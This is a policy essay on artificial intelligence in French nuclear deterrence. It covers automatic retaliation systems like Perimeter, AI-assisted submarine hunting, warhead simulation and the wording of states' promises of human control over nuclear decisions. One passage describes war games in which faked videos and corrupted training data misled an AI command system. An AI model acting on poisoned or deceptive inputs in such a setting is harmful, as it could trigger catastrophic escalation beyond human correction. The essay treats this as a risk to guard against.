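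The machine also deters only enemies who know about it. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, and Western readers learned of it only in the 1990s, which weakens De Neve's argument that the Soviet Union wanted to show the United States that any first strike would bring a nuclear response. Yarynich more convincingly said it was built so that Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait when an alarm sounded, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. In De Neve's summary, Hautecouverture similarly writes that the Soviets saw the system as stabilising, partly because the final decision would not rest on one leader amid chaos, while Western observers found it opaque and potentially uncontrollable.

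The best argument for a system like Perimeter is that it gives leaders the freedom to wait before retaliating. This applies mainly to a state that fears losing its land-based missiles in a first strike. Their submarines already give France and Britain that freedom, so they would take on the system's risks for much less benefit.

The machine might also fail to recognise an attack correctly. Pressure and radiation sensors can show that a nuclear weapon has exploded, but not who sent it. The Soviet designers had one main enemy in mind. A French machine would have to tell a Russian attack from one by another state, or from an accident with a French weapon, before it chose a target. Modern AI could weigh more kinds of evidence than Perimeter's sensors provided, including intelligence from before the attack. De Neve points out that Perimeter followed fixed conditions, while an AI system may reach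 a conclusion that its operators cannot explain. An AI system might therefore recognise attacks better but fail in less predictable ways.

An enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war between others, could also try to deceive the machine. De Neve describes war games for senior officials from NATO countries in which faked videos and invented statements misled an AI command system. In some scenarios the attackers had corrupted the system's training data. Officials can sometimes recognise a deception because it makes no political sense, but an automatic system would act before they could intervene.

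De Neve recounts that in June 1980 a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a warning that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. The figure then rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when a third call cancelled the alarm, which investigators traced to a faulty computer chip worth about a dollar. Perimeter would not have launched on such a warning, since it waited for explosions. But the incident shows how a few minutes of human delay can leave time for a correction.

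The last two statements in the argument depend on comparing the machine with the alternatives. Suppose that a state with no protection against decapitation faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear attack each year. Submarines carrying sealed letters would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000, and the machine would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. The machine would then prevent about one attack every 10,000 years compared with no protection, but only one every 100,000 years compared with the letters. If an accidental launch would be as bad as an attack, the machine must cause fewer than one accidental launch every 100,000 years to be worth building. Nobody could demonstrate such reliability for a system that has never operated during the event it is meant to detect.

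There is also a moral objection. Once the attack has happened, deterrence has failed, and retaliation would kill huge numbers of people without saving those already dead. Supporters of automatic retaliation reply that it deters an enemy precisely because it does not depend on anyone's mercy. But the writer of a letter to a submarine commander can threaten retaliation without making it inevitable, since the enemy doesn't know what is in the letter. The writer can still order restraint, which a fully automatic launcher would rule out.

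### The French refusal

Fayet says that using AI to replace the human decision to retaliate after a decapitating attack is "extremely theoretical" and unthinkable in France. She supports this with the statement, mentioned earlier, that French doctrine cannot accept an AI that runs a whole nuclear mission unsupervised. She presents this statement as a conclusion of the defence ministry's ethics committee, quoted by General Réal.

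The words are almost certainly Réal's own. Fayet's footnote cites Réal's article of May 2019, but the ministry did not set up the committee until January 2020, and the committee's opinion on autonomy, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), dates from 29 April 2021. Réal's sentence is the view of an officer in higher training, and it carries less authority than an opinion from the ministry's advisory body.

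The sentence is also too narrow to fully support Fayet's argument. Réal was writing about an AI on board a weapon or aircraft that carried out an entire mission, whereas a Perimeter-like system could send the order automatically and still leave human crews to fly the aircraft. Fayet's English translation contains a further warning about combining the on-board AI with an autonomous command system, but the French text printed beside it does not.

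The ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, and some of its reasons would also apply to automatic retaliation. According to a summary by sdquebec.ca (2021), the committee argued that autonomous weapons would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how to use its armed forces. They would also violate military ethics, and there would be no assurance that they complied with the laws of war. A machine that retaliated after the president's death would clearly break the chain of command.

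The Comité d'éthique de la défense's definition fits automatic retaliation poorly. The committee distinguishes weapons that can change their behaviour beyond the limits set for their use from weapons that have some autonomy but remain under human control, and it recommended that France renounce only the first type. A launcher that followed one fixed rule would fit neither category, because it would not change its behaviour and nobody would control it. The French position against automatic nuclear retaliation therefore rests more on the president's sole authority over nuclear use than on these texts.

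De Neve wants Belgium, which hosts American nuclear weapons by most public estimates, to press its European partners to reaffirm human control of nuclear decisions. He says AI must never act autonomously when the use of nuclear weapons is at stake, but he would accept a human either in the loop or on the loop. Even Perimeter, if the account of it as fully automatic is right, could have a human on the loop, so for the launch order only a human in the loop meets his condition that AI never act autonomously.

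De Neve's history gives some reason to think states will be careful. In the late 1980s, the American SAPE programme tested AI that used reconnaissance data to plan attacks on Soviet mobile missiles, but the software had no control over weapons. Hautecouverture argues that technical failures in the same period repeatedly led armed forces to return to human control and add cross-checks. De Neve adds that, on the public evidence, states automated parts of their nuclear systems to preserve their ability to retaliate, and never to let a machine strike first. However, there are few cases, and the most important Soviet one is still disputed.

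### Threatening to let a machine decide

A state could also use automation to frighten an opponent. Réal warned that an adversary might boast about AI in its nuclear forces, and he called the likely French reaction "self-deterrence". The adversary could cause this reaction without having built anything.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a similar idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025). A leader who threatens nuclear war to keep conquered territory may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would invite destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that automating the launch would make the threat more believable, because the leader would be less able to back down later. Automation would also make an unwanted nuclear war more likely.

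The researchers ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia, and the researchers varied the accompanying nuclear threat. Some threats were ambiguous, some were explicit but left the launch to humans, and some involved an automated launch system. The results supported the theory. Automation could make the threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a convenient result.

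The experiments are the closest available evidence for Réal's fear, but they measured reactions to a written scenario. The respondents had no intelligence officers to question the Russian claim, no allies to consult, and no responsibility for the outcome. Members of parliament do not decide whether Britain uses nuclear weapons, and because there are only 650 of them, a sample can detect only fairly large effects. The experiments also did not include French leaders, whose doctrine and relations with NATO differ from Britain's.

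The results also don't support automatic retaliation as a defence. The imagined threat protected an invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to ensure a response to a nuclear attack. A more believable threat can also provoke the other side. A government that believed a Russian machine might launch by mistake could back down, but it could also raise its own alert level or try to disable the machine before it launched.

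## AI and the survival of submarines, aircraft and missiles

AI can make a president more likely to use nuclear weapons even if it plays no part in warnings, advice or orders. If AI helped an enemy find French submarines, the president could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate later, so waiting for certainty would be risky. A government in that position might fire earlier in a crisis, or build more weapons so that enough would survive an attack. It might do so even if the enemy had found nothing, because it can only guess how well the enemy's search is going.

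### The search for a submarine at sea

Seawater stops radar almost at once and light within a few hundred metres, but sound can travel through it for hundreds of kilometres. Navies therefore search for submarines mainly by listening. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed, behind ships or on floating buoys pick up waves, whales and merchant ships, and occasionally the faint, steady tones of a submarine's pumps or propeller. A machine-learning classifier could learn to recognise those tones and continuously compare recordings from hundreds of hydrophones, which no team of analysts could do by ear.

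Other data could narrow the search. Satellite images can show that a submarine has left its berth. Radar satellites may detect a slight disturbance on the surface above a submarine, but this disturbance becomes very weak when the boat moves slowly at depth. Magnetic sensors on aircraft can detect a steel hull, but only within about a kilometre.

Software could combine these clues into a map that gives the probability of finding the submarine in each part of the ocean. Even a failed search improves the map. Suppose the submarine is equally likely to be in the northern or southern half of an area, and the navy searches the north with a 40% chance of finding it if it is there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that it is in the north falls from 50% to 37.5%. Investigators used this method to help locate the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in the Atlantic in 2011, nearly two years after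 the crash. A submarine is harder to find than a wreck because it moves, so the map goes out of date during the search.

A rough calculation shows how much better software could help. Suppose a hydrophone can detect a submarine 5 km away, and new software lets it recognise a signal a quarter as strong. If sound weakens with the square of distance, the range doubles to 10 km. The number of hydrophones needed to cover everywhere the submarine could have gone since its last known position is roughly:

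number of hydrophones = (speed × time ÷ detection range)²

At a quiet 9 km/h, the submarine could be up to 216 km away after one day. Covering that area would take about 1,870 hydrophones with the old software and 470 with the new. After two days it would take 1,870 even with the new software, and after ten days about 47,000.

The calculation ignores coasts, moving sensors and the narrow passages where a navy would concentrate its search, all of which help the searcher. It also ignores layers of warmer and colder water, which bend sound and leave zones where a hydrophone records almost nothing from a nearby boat. Software can predict where those zones are, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the hydrophone. Submarine designers can also cancel the whole improvement by cutting a boat's noise to a quarter.

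Only a few navies can put real numbers into this formula. Dufer told the 2024 conference on French deterrence that the missile submarines make less noise than a shoal of snapping shrimp, according to CEA – Fondation Charles de Gaulle. Snapping shrimp are among the noisiest animals in warm, shallow seas, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The submarines' actual noise level is secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for an enemy to train its software, which would need recordings of French submarines.

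### The way out of Brest

The best place to get such recordings is near the submarines' base. Every French missile submarine must pass through the narrow strait between the bay of Brest and the Atlantic. An enemy could lay mines there, hide hydrophones on the seabed or station a submarine outside. If it recorded a departing boat, it would gain training data for its classifier and a starting point for its search.

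The French navy could use underwater drones to scan the seabed along this route with sonar. Software would compare each new image with earlier ones and flag any object that had appeared since, and a second drone or a diver would inspect it. AI is much better suited to this job than to searching the open ocean, because the area is small and known in advance, and repeated surveys supply plenty of examples. A false alarm would mainly cause delay, which could matter if the president wanted a second submarine at sea quickly, but a missed mine could sink one of France's four ballistic missile submarines.

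### Getting aircraft past air defences

Aircraft are much easier to detect than submarines, so the crews of France's nuclear-armed Rafales depend on avoiding or confusing enemy defences. They can fly low, choose a route between radars, and jam the ones they cannot avoid. AI could replan the route when an unexpected radar switched on, or recognise a type of radar signal that was missing from the aircraft's library. Drones could fly ahead as decoys or carry the jammers, so that the pilots would not give away their own position.

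In October 2024 the French defence ministry announced a combat drone to accompany the next major version of the Rafale from 2033. That version is also due to carry France's next nuclear missile. The drone would also have conventional uses, and the announcement left its role in a nuclear raid unclear.

Fayet notes that nuclear forces also rely on conventional forces to open a corridor or make diversionary attacks. Under NATO's SNOWCAT arrangement, conventional aircraft give the alliance's nuclear raids this kind of support. Forward deterrence would let partners give French crews similar help.

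Escort drones carry no nuclear weapons, but they complicate the president's power to recall a nuclear air raid. If the pilots turned back but a drone that had lost its radio link kept attacking radars, the enemy might conclude that the raid was still under way. Engineers could program drones to return home when they lose contact, but then an enemy could strip the Rafales of their escort by jamming the link. This choice has to be made before the raid.

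Forward deterrence also lets France disperse its aircraft to allied bases in a crisis. OSW reported in July that the first Franco-German exercise under the policy involved two Rafales at Germany's Nörvenich air base.

AI makes dispersing aircraft somewhat less useful, because software can search satellite images of every large airfield in Europe for Rafales, tanker aircraft and extra guards. Governments can do this, and so can private analysts using commercial images. But an enemy that located all the aircraft would still have to hit many bases in several countries before any aircraft took off. Dispersal therefore protects the aircraft more by multiplying the targets than by hiding them, so it would keep much of its value even against an enemy with excellent software.

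### Warheads without nuclear tests

A missile that survives an attack deters an enemy only if the enemy believes its warhead works. The military directorate of the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) runs the Simulation programme that certifies French warheads. Sébastien Barré, who directs the CEA's weapons work, told the 2024 conference that the programme's scientists study the basic physics, turn it into equations that large computers can solve, and check the results against experiments that reproduce part of a weapon's operation.

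The main experiments take place at two installations. The Laser Mégajoule focuses 176 beams on a target a few millimetres across. According to the CEA (2026), this heats and compresses matter to conditions found in nuclear weapons and the cores of stars. At Epure, which France shares with Britain, engineers take X-ray images of materials as explosives compress them, without a nuclear explosion. The CEA's EXA1 computers run the simulations and can perform more than 100 million billion operations a second.

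In 2023 Fayet wrote that this programme "probably" used AI. CEA's *Apprentissage automatique Intelligence artificielle* (2024), an issue of its military directorate's scientific journal, provides stronger evidence. It contains articles on automating work at the Laser Mégajoule, monitoring supercomputers, speeding up physics simulations and designing new energetic materials, which include explosives.

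Another article, by four researchers, concerns a program that simulates an object re-entering the atmosphere. At re-entry speeds, the air around the object becomes so hot that it reacts chemically, and calculating the reactions takes up most of the computing time. The four had also worked on *Accelerating hypersonic reentry simulations using deep learning-based hybridization (with guarantees)* (Novello, Poëtte and colleagues, 2022), which addresses the same difficulty. The researchers used deep learning to speed up the simulation and developed methods to guarantee its accuracy.

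A CEA job advertisement describes similar work on the turbulent mixing of materials in fusion experiments. When a light fluid pushes against a heavier one, small ripples at their boundary grow and the two mix, which can spoil the compression of fusion fuel. The military directorate is training models on detailed simulations of this process. It wants models that scientists can interpret and that use little enough computing power to be built into its larger codes.

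These sources show that the directorate responsible for French warheads develops AI for several of the tools it needs to certify them, but not that AI has helped certify any particular warhead. Novello and colleagues present their problem as planetary re-entry, and the job advertisement refers to fusion experiments. Warheads also re-enter the atmosphere and contain fusion fuel, so it is reasonable to infer some military use, but its extent is unknown.

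Even if AI does contribute, it is less dangerous here than in a crisis briefing, because scientists have years to check a result and can compare it with the slower, conventional calculation. Barré said that new engineers simulate past nuclear tests, including failed ones, without knowing the results. The same exercise could expose errors in a neural network, as long as it was not trained on those tests. Errors would be harder to find if a warhead differed from anything France ever exploded. A fault in its simulation could affect every warhead of that type, and France has very few types.

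### Brustlein and Réal on a small arsenal

Corentin Brustlein, then head of Ifri's security studies centre, set out the main argument that AI weakens deterrence in a 2018 interview with the French website *Atlantico*. AI could make intelligence services far better at locating targets that had been very hard to strike, such as mobile missile launchers. Nuclear powers would then worry about weapons they had considered relatively safe, on land or under water, and might use them sooner. In Fayet's English translation, Brustlein says that AI "is going to" improve intelligence. In the original French, he says *on pense que* ("people think that") it will and puts the later steps in the conditional, so he was describing a danger without predicting when or whether it would arrive.

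By November 2024 he was treating transparent oceans as a distant prospect. Introducing a panel at the deterrence conference, he listed them among breakthroughs that people often discuss but that are slow to arrive. He added that they might still affect deterrence one day, so France had to prepare for them.

Mobile launchers have also been hard to find, even though satellites can photograph them more easily than submarines. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile forces, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. AI can now search an image in seconds and learn which barns, tunnels or forest tracks a launcher tends to use, but it still needs a satellite overhead to take the image. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h can be up to 20 km away half an hour after the last image, but only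 about 3 km away after five minutes. An enemy would therefore need many more satellites, better software, and a missile fast enough to arrive before the launcher moved again.

General Réal argued in 2019 that a nuclear power that refused to use AI, even in functions unrelated to nuclear weapons, could lose confidence in the tactical forces that support its deterrent. He thought this risk was greatest against an enemy that could also attack through cyberspace and outer space.

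The French air force is the clearest case for his view. Suppose four Rafales attack and each has a 50% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If better enemy software reduced each aircraft's chance to 20%, that figure would fall to 59%, though French jammers or drones that used AI might raise it again somewhat. Sending more aircraft would help much less if they could all fail for the same reason, for instance because the enemy had found a way to defeat their jamming.

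Brustlein's concern applies more to the submarines. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of locating any one of them at a given moment. If two are at sea, the chance of locating both is 1%, but only if the two searches are independent. A new way of processing sound might expose every submarine at sea at once. If there were a 5% chance that the enemy had such a method, the chance of it locating them all would be at least 5%, however many France sent to sea. A small fleet also has few boats to lose, and four boats of the same design could share the same weakness.

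An enemy would still need to be extremely confident of success before attacking. It would have to track every submarine at sea, destroy each one before it could fire, and deal with the aircraft at about the same time. A 90% chance of success would leave a 10% chance of retaliation by a boat with 16 missiles, each able to carry several warheads. AI could frighten French leaders long before it made a disarming attack attractive, so Brustlein's argument depends heavily on what those leaders believe.

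Réal and Brustlein agree on some points. Réal also wanted AI to identify and track enemy launchers, stealth aircraft and submarines far more efficiently. This would help a second-strike force detect a hostile submarine off Brest or an air defence battery on a bomber's route, but it would contribute much less to retaliation against fixed targets such as cities or government centres. However, an enemy could not easily distinguish defensive tracking from preparations to destroy its own nuclear forces, and might react just as Brustlein feared.

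Both arguments are compatible with using AI in mine clearance and electronic warfare while keeping it out of the nuclear order. Réal's argument is stronger for the next few years, because aircraft already face improving air defences and no public evidence suggests that anyone can reliably track French submarines. This lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, since a navy that could track them would have good reason to keep that secret.

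France may respond to vulnerability by building more weapons before it considers firing earlier. The Assemblée nationale heard in April 2026 that Macron's new doctrine had dropped the phrase "strict sufficiency", which officials had long used to justify a small arsenal. Maitre did not list the detection of submarines among the possible reasons for enlarging the arsenal.

### When a conventional attack threatens nuclear forces

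Conventional weapons can destroy submarines, aircraft and launchers, so a state may feel its nuclear deterrent is in danger even in a conventional war. Specialists call this overlap between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. The threat can be deliberate or accidental. Russia might bomb Nörvenich to destroy German fighters and hit visiting French nuclear aircraft. A NATO navy hunting Russian attack submarines might follow a missile submarine without knowing which kind it had found.

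Sensors contribute to the problem as much as missiles. A conventional missile poses little danger to a mobile launcher if nobody knows where the launcher is. Once AI can find the launcher quickly enough, the same missile that a government bought to hit depots and bridges can also threaten part of the enemy's second-strike forces, so the enemy has much more reason to fear it.

A conventional missile launch may also be mistaken for a nuclear one. Warning satellites and radars can measure a missile's path but cannot determine what kind of warhead it carries. France's only ballistic missiles today are nuclear, so a conventional one would create a new ambiguity. According to Arms Control Today's *Europe Seeks Medium-Range Missile Response*, a French parliamentary report noted that the armed forces preferred a ballistic design for a new missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Such a missile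 could cover that distance in about 15 minutes, whereas a subsonic cruise missile would need more than two hours. The shorter flight makes the ballistic missile more useful against moving targets and therefore more worrying to a state that relies on mobile launchers.

### France's concern about German missiles

This problem has become a diplomatic issue between France and Germany. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that French officials were pressing Germany to explain when and how it would use long-range missiles in a war with Russia. Meduza's *France presses Germany to clarify how it would use long-range missiles* (2026) relays the main points, and Guo Guanghao's *法国要求德国解释怎么用远程导弹* (2026), for the Chinese outlet Guancha, gives a fuller account. All the officials quoted are unnamed, so the reports are good evidence of talks but weaker evidence of agreed government policy.

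Germany is buying and developing ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 km to more than 2,000 km. It is discussing buying American Tomahawks, which fly at least 1,600 km, and plans a longer-range weapon with Britain. Arms Control Today notes that such missiles could reach Russian targets as far as the Urals. Several bases for Russia's mobile intercontinental missiles lie west of the Urals, including Teykovo, north-east of Moscow.

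One French official warned that if Russia misread a signal, "you could get to the nuclear threshold without realizing". The French also fear that forward deterrence will lead Moscow to hold France responsible for what its partners do. If Germany decided on its own to fire a conventional missile, Russia might direct its response at France, whose nuclear weapons back Germany. French officials said long experience had given them a nuclear "grammar and vocabulary" that the Germans lacked. They wanted a clear and largely public doctrine for conventional missiles, so that Russia would be less likely to misunderstand their use.

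A senior German official told the newspaper that Berlin fully agreed on the need for a common doctrine and had started the discussion on conventional deterrence three years earlier. He blamed the delay on France's internal debate about its nuclear strategy. He thought the talks might produce a joint statement by Germany, France and Britain, though an agreement was still a long way off. A British official considered the French concern excessive and said that allies should welcome the rapid change in German strategy.

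Il Sole 24 Ore's *European Defence* reported in May 2026 that French officials wanted to join the British-German long-range missile project because it would narrow the gap between conventional and nuclear deterrence. According to the EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, if Russia quickly seized territory in the Baltic states and threatened nuclear use to keep it, European leaders without strong conventional forces might have to choose between giving way and a French nuclear warning. Long-range missiles would give them another way to inflict damage on Russia. The missiles could make nuclear use in a war less likely or more likely, depending largely on their targets.

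The British official described command centres and logistics hubs as the main targets of such strikes. Striking command centres is more dangerous, because a post that directs conventional troops may also help to control nuclear forces. The press accounts do not mention AI, but European armies are adopting software that proposes targets, and a program that ranked command posts only by their importance to the ground war could place one with a nuclear role near the top. A German officer, as the human in the loop, might approve the strike without knowing about that role. France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group in 2026 to discuss how conventional missiles, missile defence and French nuclear forces should fit together. The group could address this risk by agreeing which targets need approval from political leaders, but the staffs would first have to know which Russian posts serve both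 purposes.

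## What the promises of human control cover

The existing promises of human control concern the use of nuclear weapons, so a German officer who approved a conventional strike on a Russian nuclear command post would break none of them. The promises differ in how much of the work before and after a decision they include. By 2026 all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had made at least one such promise, and India and Pakistan had made similar statements. Saltini found in 2023 that all five accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped.

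### The joint texts, from 2022 to 2024

Britain made the first promise in June 2022, when its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy committed it to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it restricts who controls the weapons but still allows the ministry to use AI in those systems.

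The most detailed promise is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P3) wrote for that summer's NPT conference. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies equally to a language model and to a simple alarm circuit from the 1970s.

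In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the United States replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Congress later endorsed a narrower principle in the defence act for 2025, which, according to the Arms Control Association, requires "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. The requirement does not cover the information the president receives.

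American diplomats also tried to spread the P3 wording. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) recount in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the diplomats included it in the February 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI. They removed it before the international launch in November because consultations with allies suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the version without the nuclear sentence.

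In September 2024, the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul, produced a Blueprint for Action that repeated the P3 wording in a weaker form. The P3 had written that they "will maintain" human control, whereas the governments in Seoul agreed that maintaining it was "especially crucial". More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

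Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such commitment. It is the narrowest of the joint texts because it covers neither the information used to make the decision nor the actions that follow it.

### What survived at the 2026 summit in Spain

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. It retains the Seoul sentence only indirectly, by building on the Blueprint as a whole.

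The closest surviving language concerns decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The participants also recommended voluntary crisis-communication arrangements and agreed that the right degree of human involvement depends on the function, the setting and human factors such as training and fatigue. The P3 paper contains nothing as specific about the condition of the person in the loop. The language on human judgement and involvement would apply to a conventional command system such as Arcadia. A government could reasonably apply it to a nuclear staff too, but the text contains no instruction to do so.

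Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present initially signed the declaration. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including France, Britain and Pakistan. Poland is the only one of the nine partners in French forward deterrence not on the list. A fourth REAIM summit is doubtful, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

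The omission did not cancel anyone's endorsement of the Seoul text. But diplomats strengthen a non-binding norm mainly by repeating it, and they did not repeat this one in A Coruña.

### The reports for the 2026 NPT conference

The nuclear-weapon states also described their policies in national reports for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. France's report, published in March 2025 and cited here in its Russian edition, *Доклад, представленный Францией в контексте действий 5, 20 и 21 Заключительного документа* (2025), restates the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. It says that strict procedures prevent anyone from activating the weapons without the president's order, and that the government can't be very open about those procedures. France also commits to keep applying the P3 paper and to promote it at the conference.

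Britain circulated a draft report for comment in the same month. The *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) states that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". This is the best available evidence of what British officials mean by political control. By this reasoning, the prime minister's sole authority is enough to maintain it, whatever software produced the briefing.

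In May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration promised that it would always keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the 2022 posture review. Without it, one person somewhere in the information chain might be enough to meet the promise, but officials can no longer exclude an action by calling it uncritical. Nothing public shows which effect the drafters wanted, or whether they noticed the difference.

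*Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on Russia's report, quotes it as promising "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leaders. The commentator knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind. Russia had previously objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lacked a clear legal definition, but "decisive human involvement" has no clear definition either.

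### The P3 sentence, word by word

The three governments introduced their promise with "Consistent with long-standing policy". They were describing what they believed they already did, so the promise presumably allowed whatever their computers were doing automatically in July 2022. This rules out the strictest reading, in which a person must approve every step, because computers had been converting infrared signals into missile tracks for decades without anyone approving each calculation.

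The paper does not specify who judges which actions are "critical", though the word "sovereign" suggests that each government judges for itself. Officials could treat an action as critical if a mistake in it might change the president's decision. Condensing 640 intelligence reports into two pages would then be critical, because one omission could push the president towards a strike. If officials instead counted only the formal steps in their procedures, such as confirming an alert or authenticating an order, the promise would not cover the summary.

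The first test fits the wording better, since an action can be critical to informing someone without appearing in a manual. The second is easier to write into a regulation but also easier to abuse, because a ministry could exempt an action from the promise by reclassifying it.

**"Informing"** almost certainly covers early warning. A leader facing a missile attack would have little other information about it, so a warning seems critical to informing that leader. It is less clear how much of the work behind a warning the promise covers. If France comes to use data from JEWEL, the planned Franco-German warning system, in nuclear decisions, German operators and software will help to inform the French president. France's promise of human control would then cover work that France only partly directs, and Germany did not sign the 2022 paper.

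**"Executing"** a decision includes transmission, authentication and launch. After launch, a ballistic missile steers itself, as it has since the 1950s, and no government regards that as a loss of human control. Human control of execution must therefore allow a machine to finish some actions that a person has started. The paper does not specify how long the machine may continue alone or how much it may decide in that time.

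The phrase "control and involvement" implies that governments must provide both. An officer who clicks "confirm" on an alert is involved, but to control the alert, the officer would surely need a way to notice that it was wrong, and the time and authority to reject it. The three governments do not spell this out in the paper, though elsewhere in it they describe procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Su and colleagues read the two passages together as implying restraint in adopting AI, with back-up measures against accidental use. But the passage on time concerns leaders' deliberation, and an officer assessing an alarm might have only a minute or two.

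Translation adds a small complication, because the paper's original language is English and the French word *contrôle* often means checking something, as in *contrôle des passeports* (passport check). A French official could in good faith understand "human control" as a lighter duty than an American official would.

The most natural reading of these promises is that a person able to refuse must be present wherever an error could change the decision or its execution. Automation bias makes presence alone a weak safeguard. But a government that required only a person's signature would not clearly violate the text.

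### Six test cases

The differences between the promises are easier to see when they apply to the same systems. Suppose that a nuclear-armed state adopts the following:

- **Fused warning:** software combines satellite and radar data into one alert, which an officer confirms without seeing the separate readings.
- **Ranked options:** software ranks the possible responses, and the head of state chooses one.
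- **Order routing:** software sends a genuine order around damaged links, and no operator approves the route.
- **Automatic retaliation:** a leader switches on a system in a crisis, and it later launches by itself if its sensors indicate nuclear explosions.
- **Nuclear drone:** the head of state orders a strike, and an uncrewed aircraft carries the weapon to the target by a route it selects.
- **Hunting nuclear forces:** AI finds another state's submarines or mobile launchers, and officers approve conventional attacks on them.

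No government has published rulings on such cases, so the marks in the tables follow from the ordinary meaning of each text, starting with the joint texts and Britain's 2022 strategy.

| Case | Britain, June 2022 | P3, July 2022, and Seoul, 2024 | US–China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused warning | Permitted: the prime minister still controls the weapons | Unclear: confirming an alert one cannot check may not be control | Permitted: it comes before the decision |
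| Ranked options | Permitted: the prime minister chooses | Unclear: the ranking may or may not be "critical" | Permitted: a human chooses |
| Order routing | Permitted: the order is the prime minister's | Unclear: sending the order executes the decision, but choosing a route may not be critical | Permitted: it comes after the decision |
| Automatic retaliation | Forbidden: no living person controls the launch | Forbidden: no person controls the assessment or the launch | Unclear: switching the system on may count as the decision |
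| Nuclear drone | Unclear: control "at all times" may include the flight | Unclear: the flight executes the decision, but missiles also fly alone | Permitted: a human ordered the strike |
| Hunting nuclear forces | Permitted: the attack uses no British nuclear weapon | Permitted: the attack is conventional | Permitted: nobody decides to use a nuclear weapon |

The second table covers the national reports. It separates the French report's statements about the president from the P3 paper that the report reaffirms.

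| Case | France and Britain, 2025 | United States, 2026 | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused warning | Permitted: sole authority concerns the order | Permitted: an officer is in the loop | Unclear: a confirmation may not be "decisive" judgement |
| Ranked options | Permitted: the leader chooses | Permitted: the president chooses | Permitted: the leader's judgement decides |
| Order routing | Permitted: the order comes from the leader | Unclear: crews check the order, but nobody approves the route | Permitted: people still play the decisive part |
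| Automatic retaliation | Unclear: the leader may have authorised it in advance | Forbidden: nobody is in the loop when it launches | Unclear: switching it on may count as decisive |
| Nuclear drone | Permitted: the leader ordered the strike | Unclear: nobody may be in the loop during the flight | Unclear: "strict control" may end if the link fails |
| Hunting nuclear forces | Permitted: the attack is conventional | Permitted: the attack is conventional | Permitted: the attack is conventional |

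Automatic retaliation is the only case that any of the texts clearly forbids, and half of them leave even that in doubt, because a leader can decide in advance to retaliate. Britain already accepts advance decisions in its letters of last resort, which contain a prime minister's instructions for a submarine commander to follow if the prime minister is dead. The commander must still judge whether the conditions have been met and carry out the instructions. If a machine did this instead, British officials could hardly claim that the control was human, though they could still call it political.

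The P3 sentence has the most "unclear" marks because it covers the most issues. The US–China statement is clearer mainly because it leaves out nearly all of them. A government that wanted fewer disputes over its text could promise less.

A ballistic missile lands within about half an hour of launch, but a nuclear-armed drone might fly for many hours, and Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, could travel for days. A war might end before such a weapon arrives. Only the American texts refer to decisions to terminate nuclear use. This wording suggests that a person should be able to recall the weapon, though the United States cannot recall its ballistic missiles.

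Every text permits the use of AI to search for an adversary's nuclear forces, so a state could keep every promise in both tables and still frighten that adversary into firing early.

### The British debate

In 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Saltini (2023) notes in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that the committee also discussed nuclear command with expert witnesses that June. One expert told the UK Parliament that human control over the use of nuclear weapons was not enough, and that decision-makers also needed accurate information and as much time as possible to decide.

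*Proceed with Caution*, the December 2023 report of the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, called on the UK government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This went far beyond the 2022 promises of human control. A complete ban would cover software that fuses warning data, ranks options or routes communications, even if a person approved its output. It might also cover the rule-based AI that nuclear-weapon states have used in these systems since the Cold War, so a treaty would first have to define AI.

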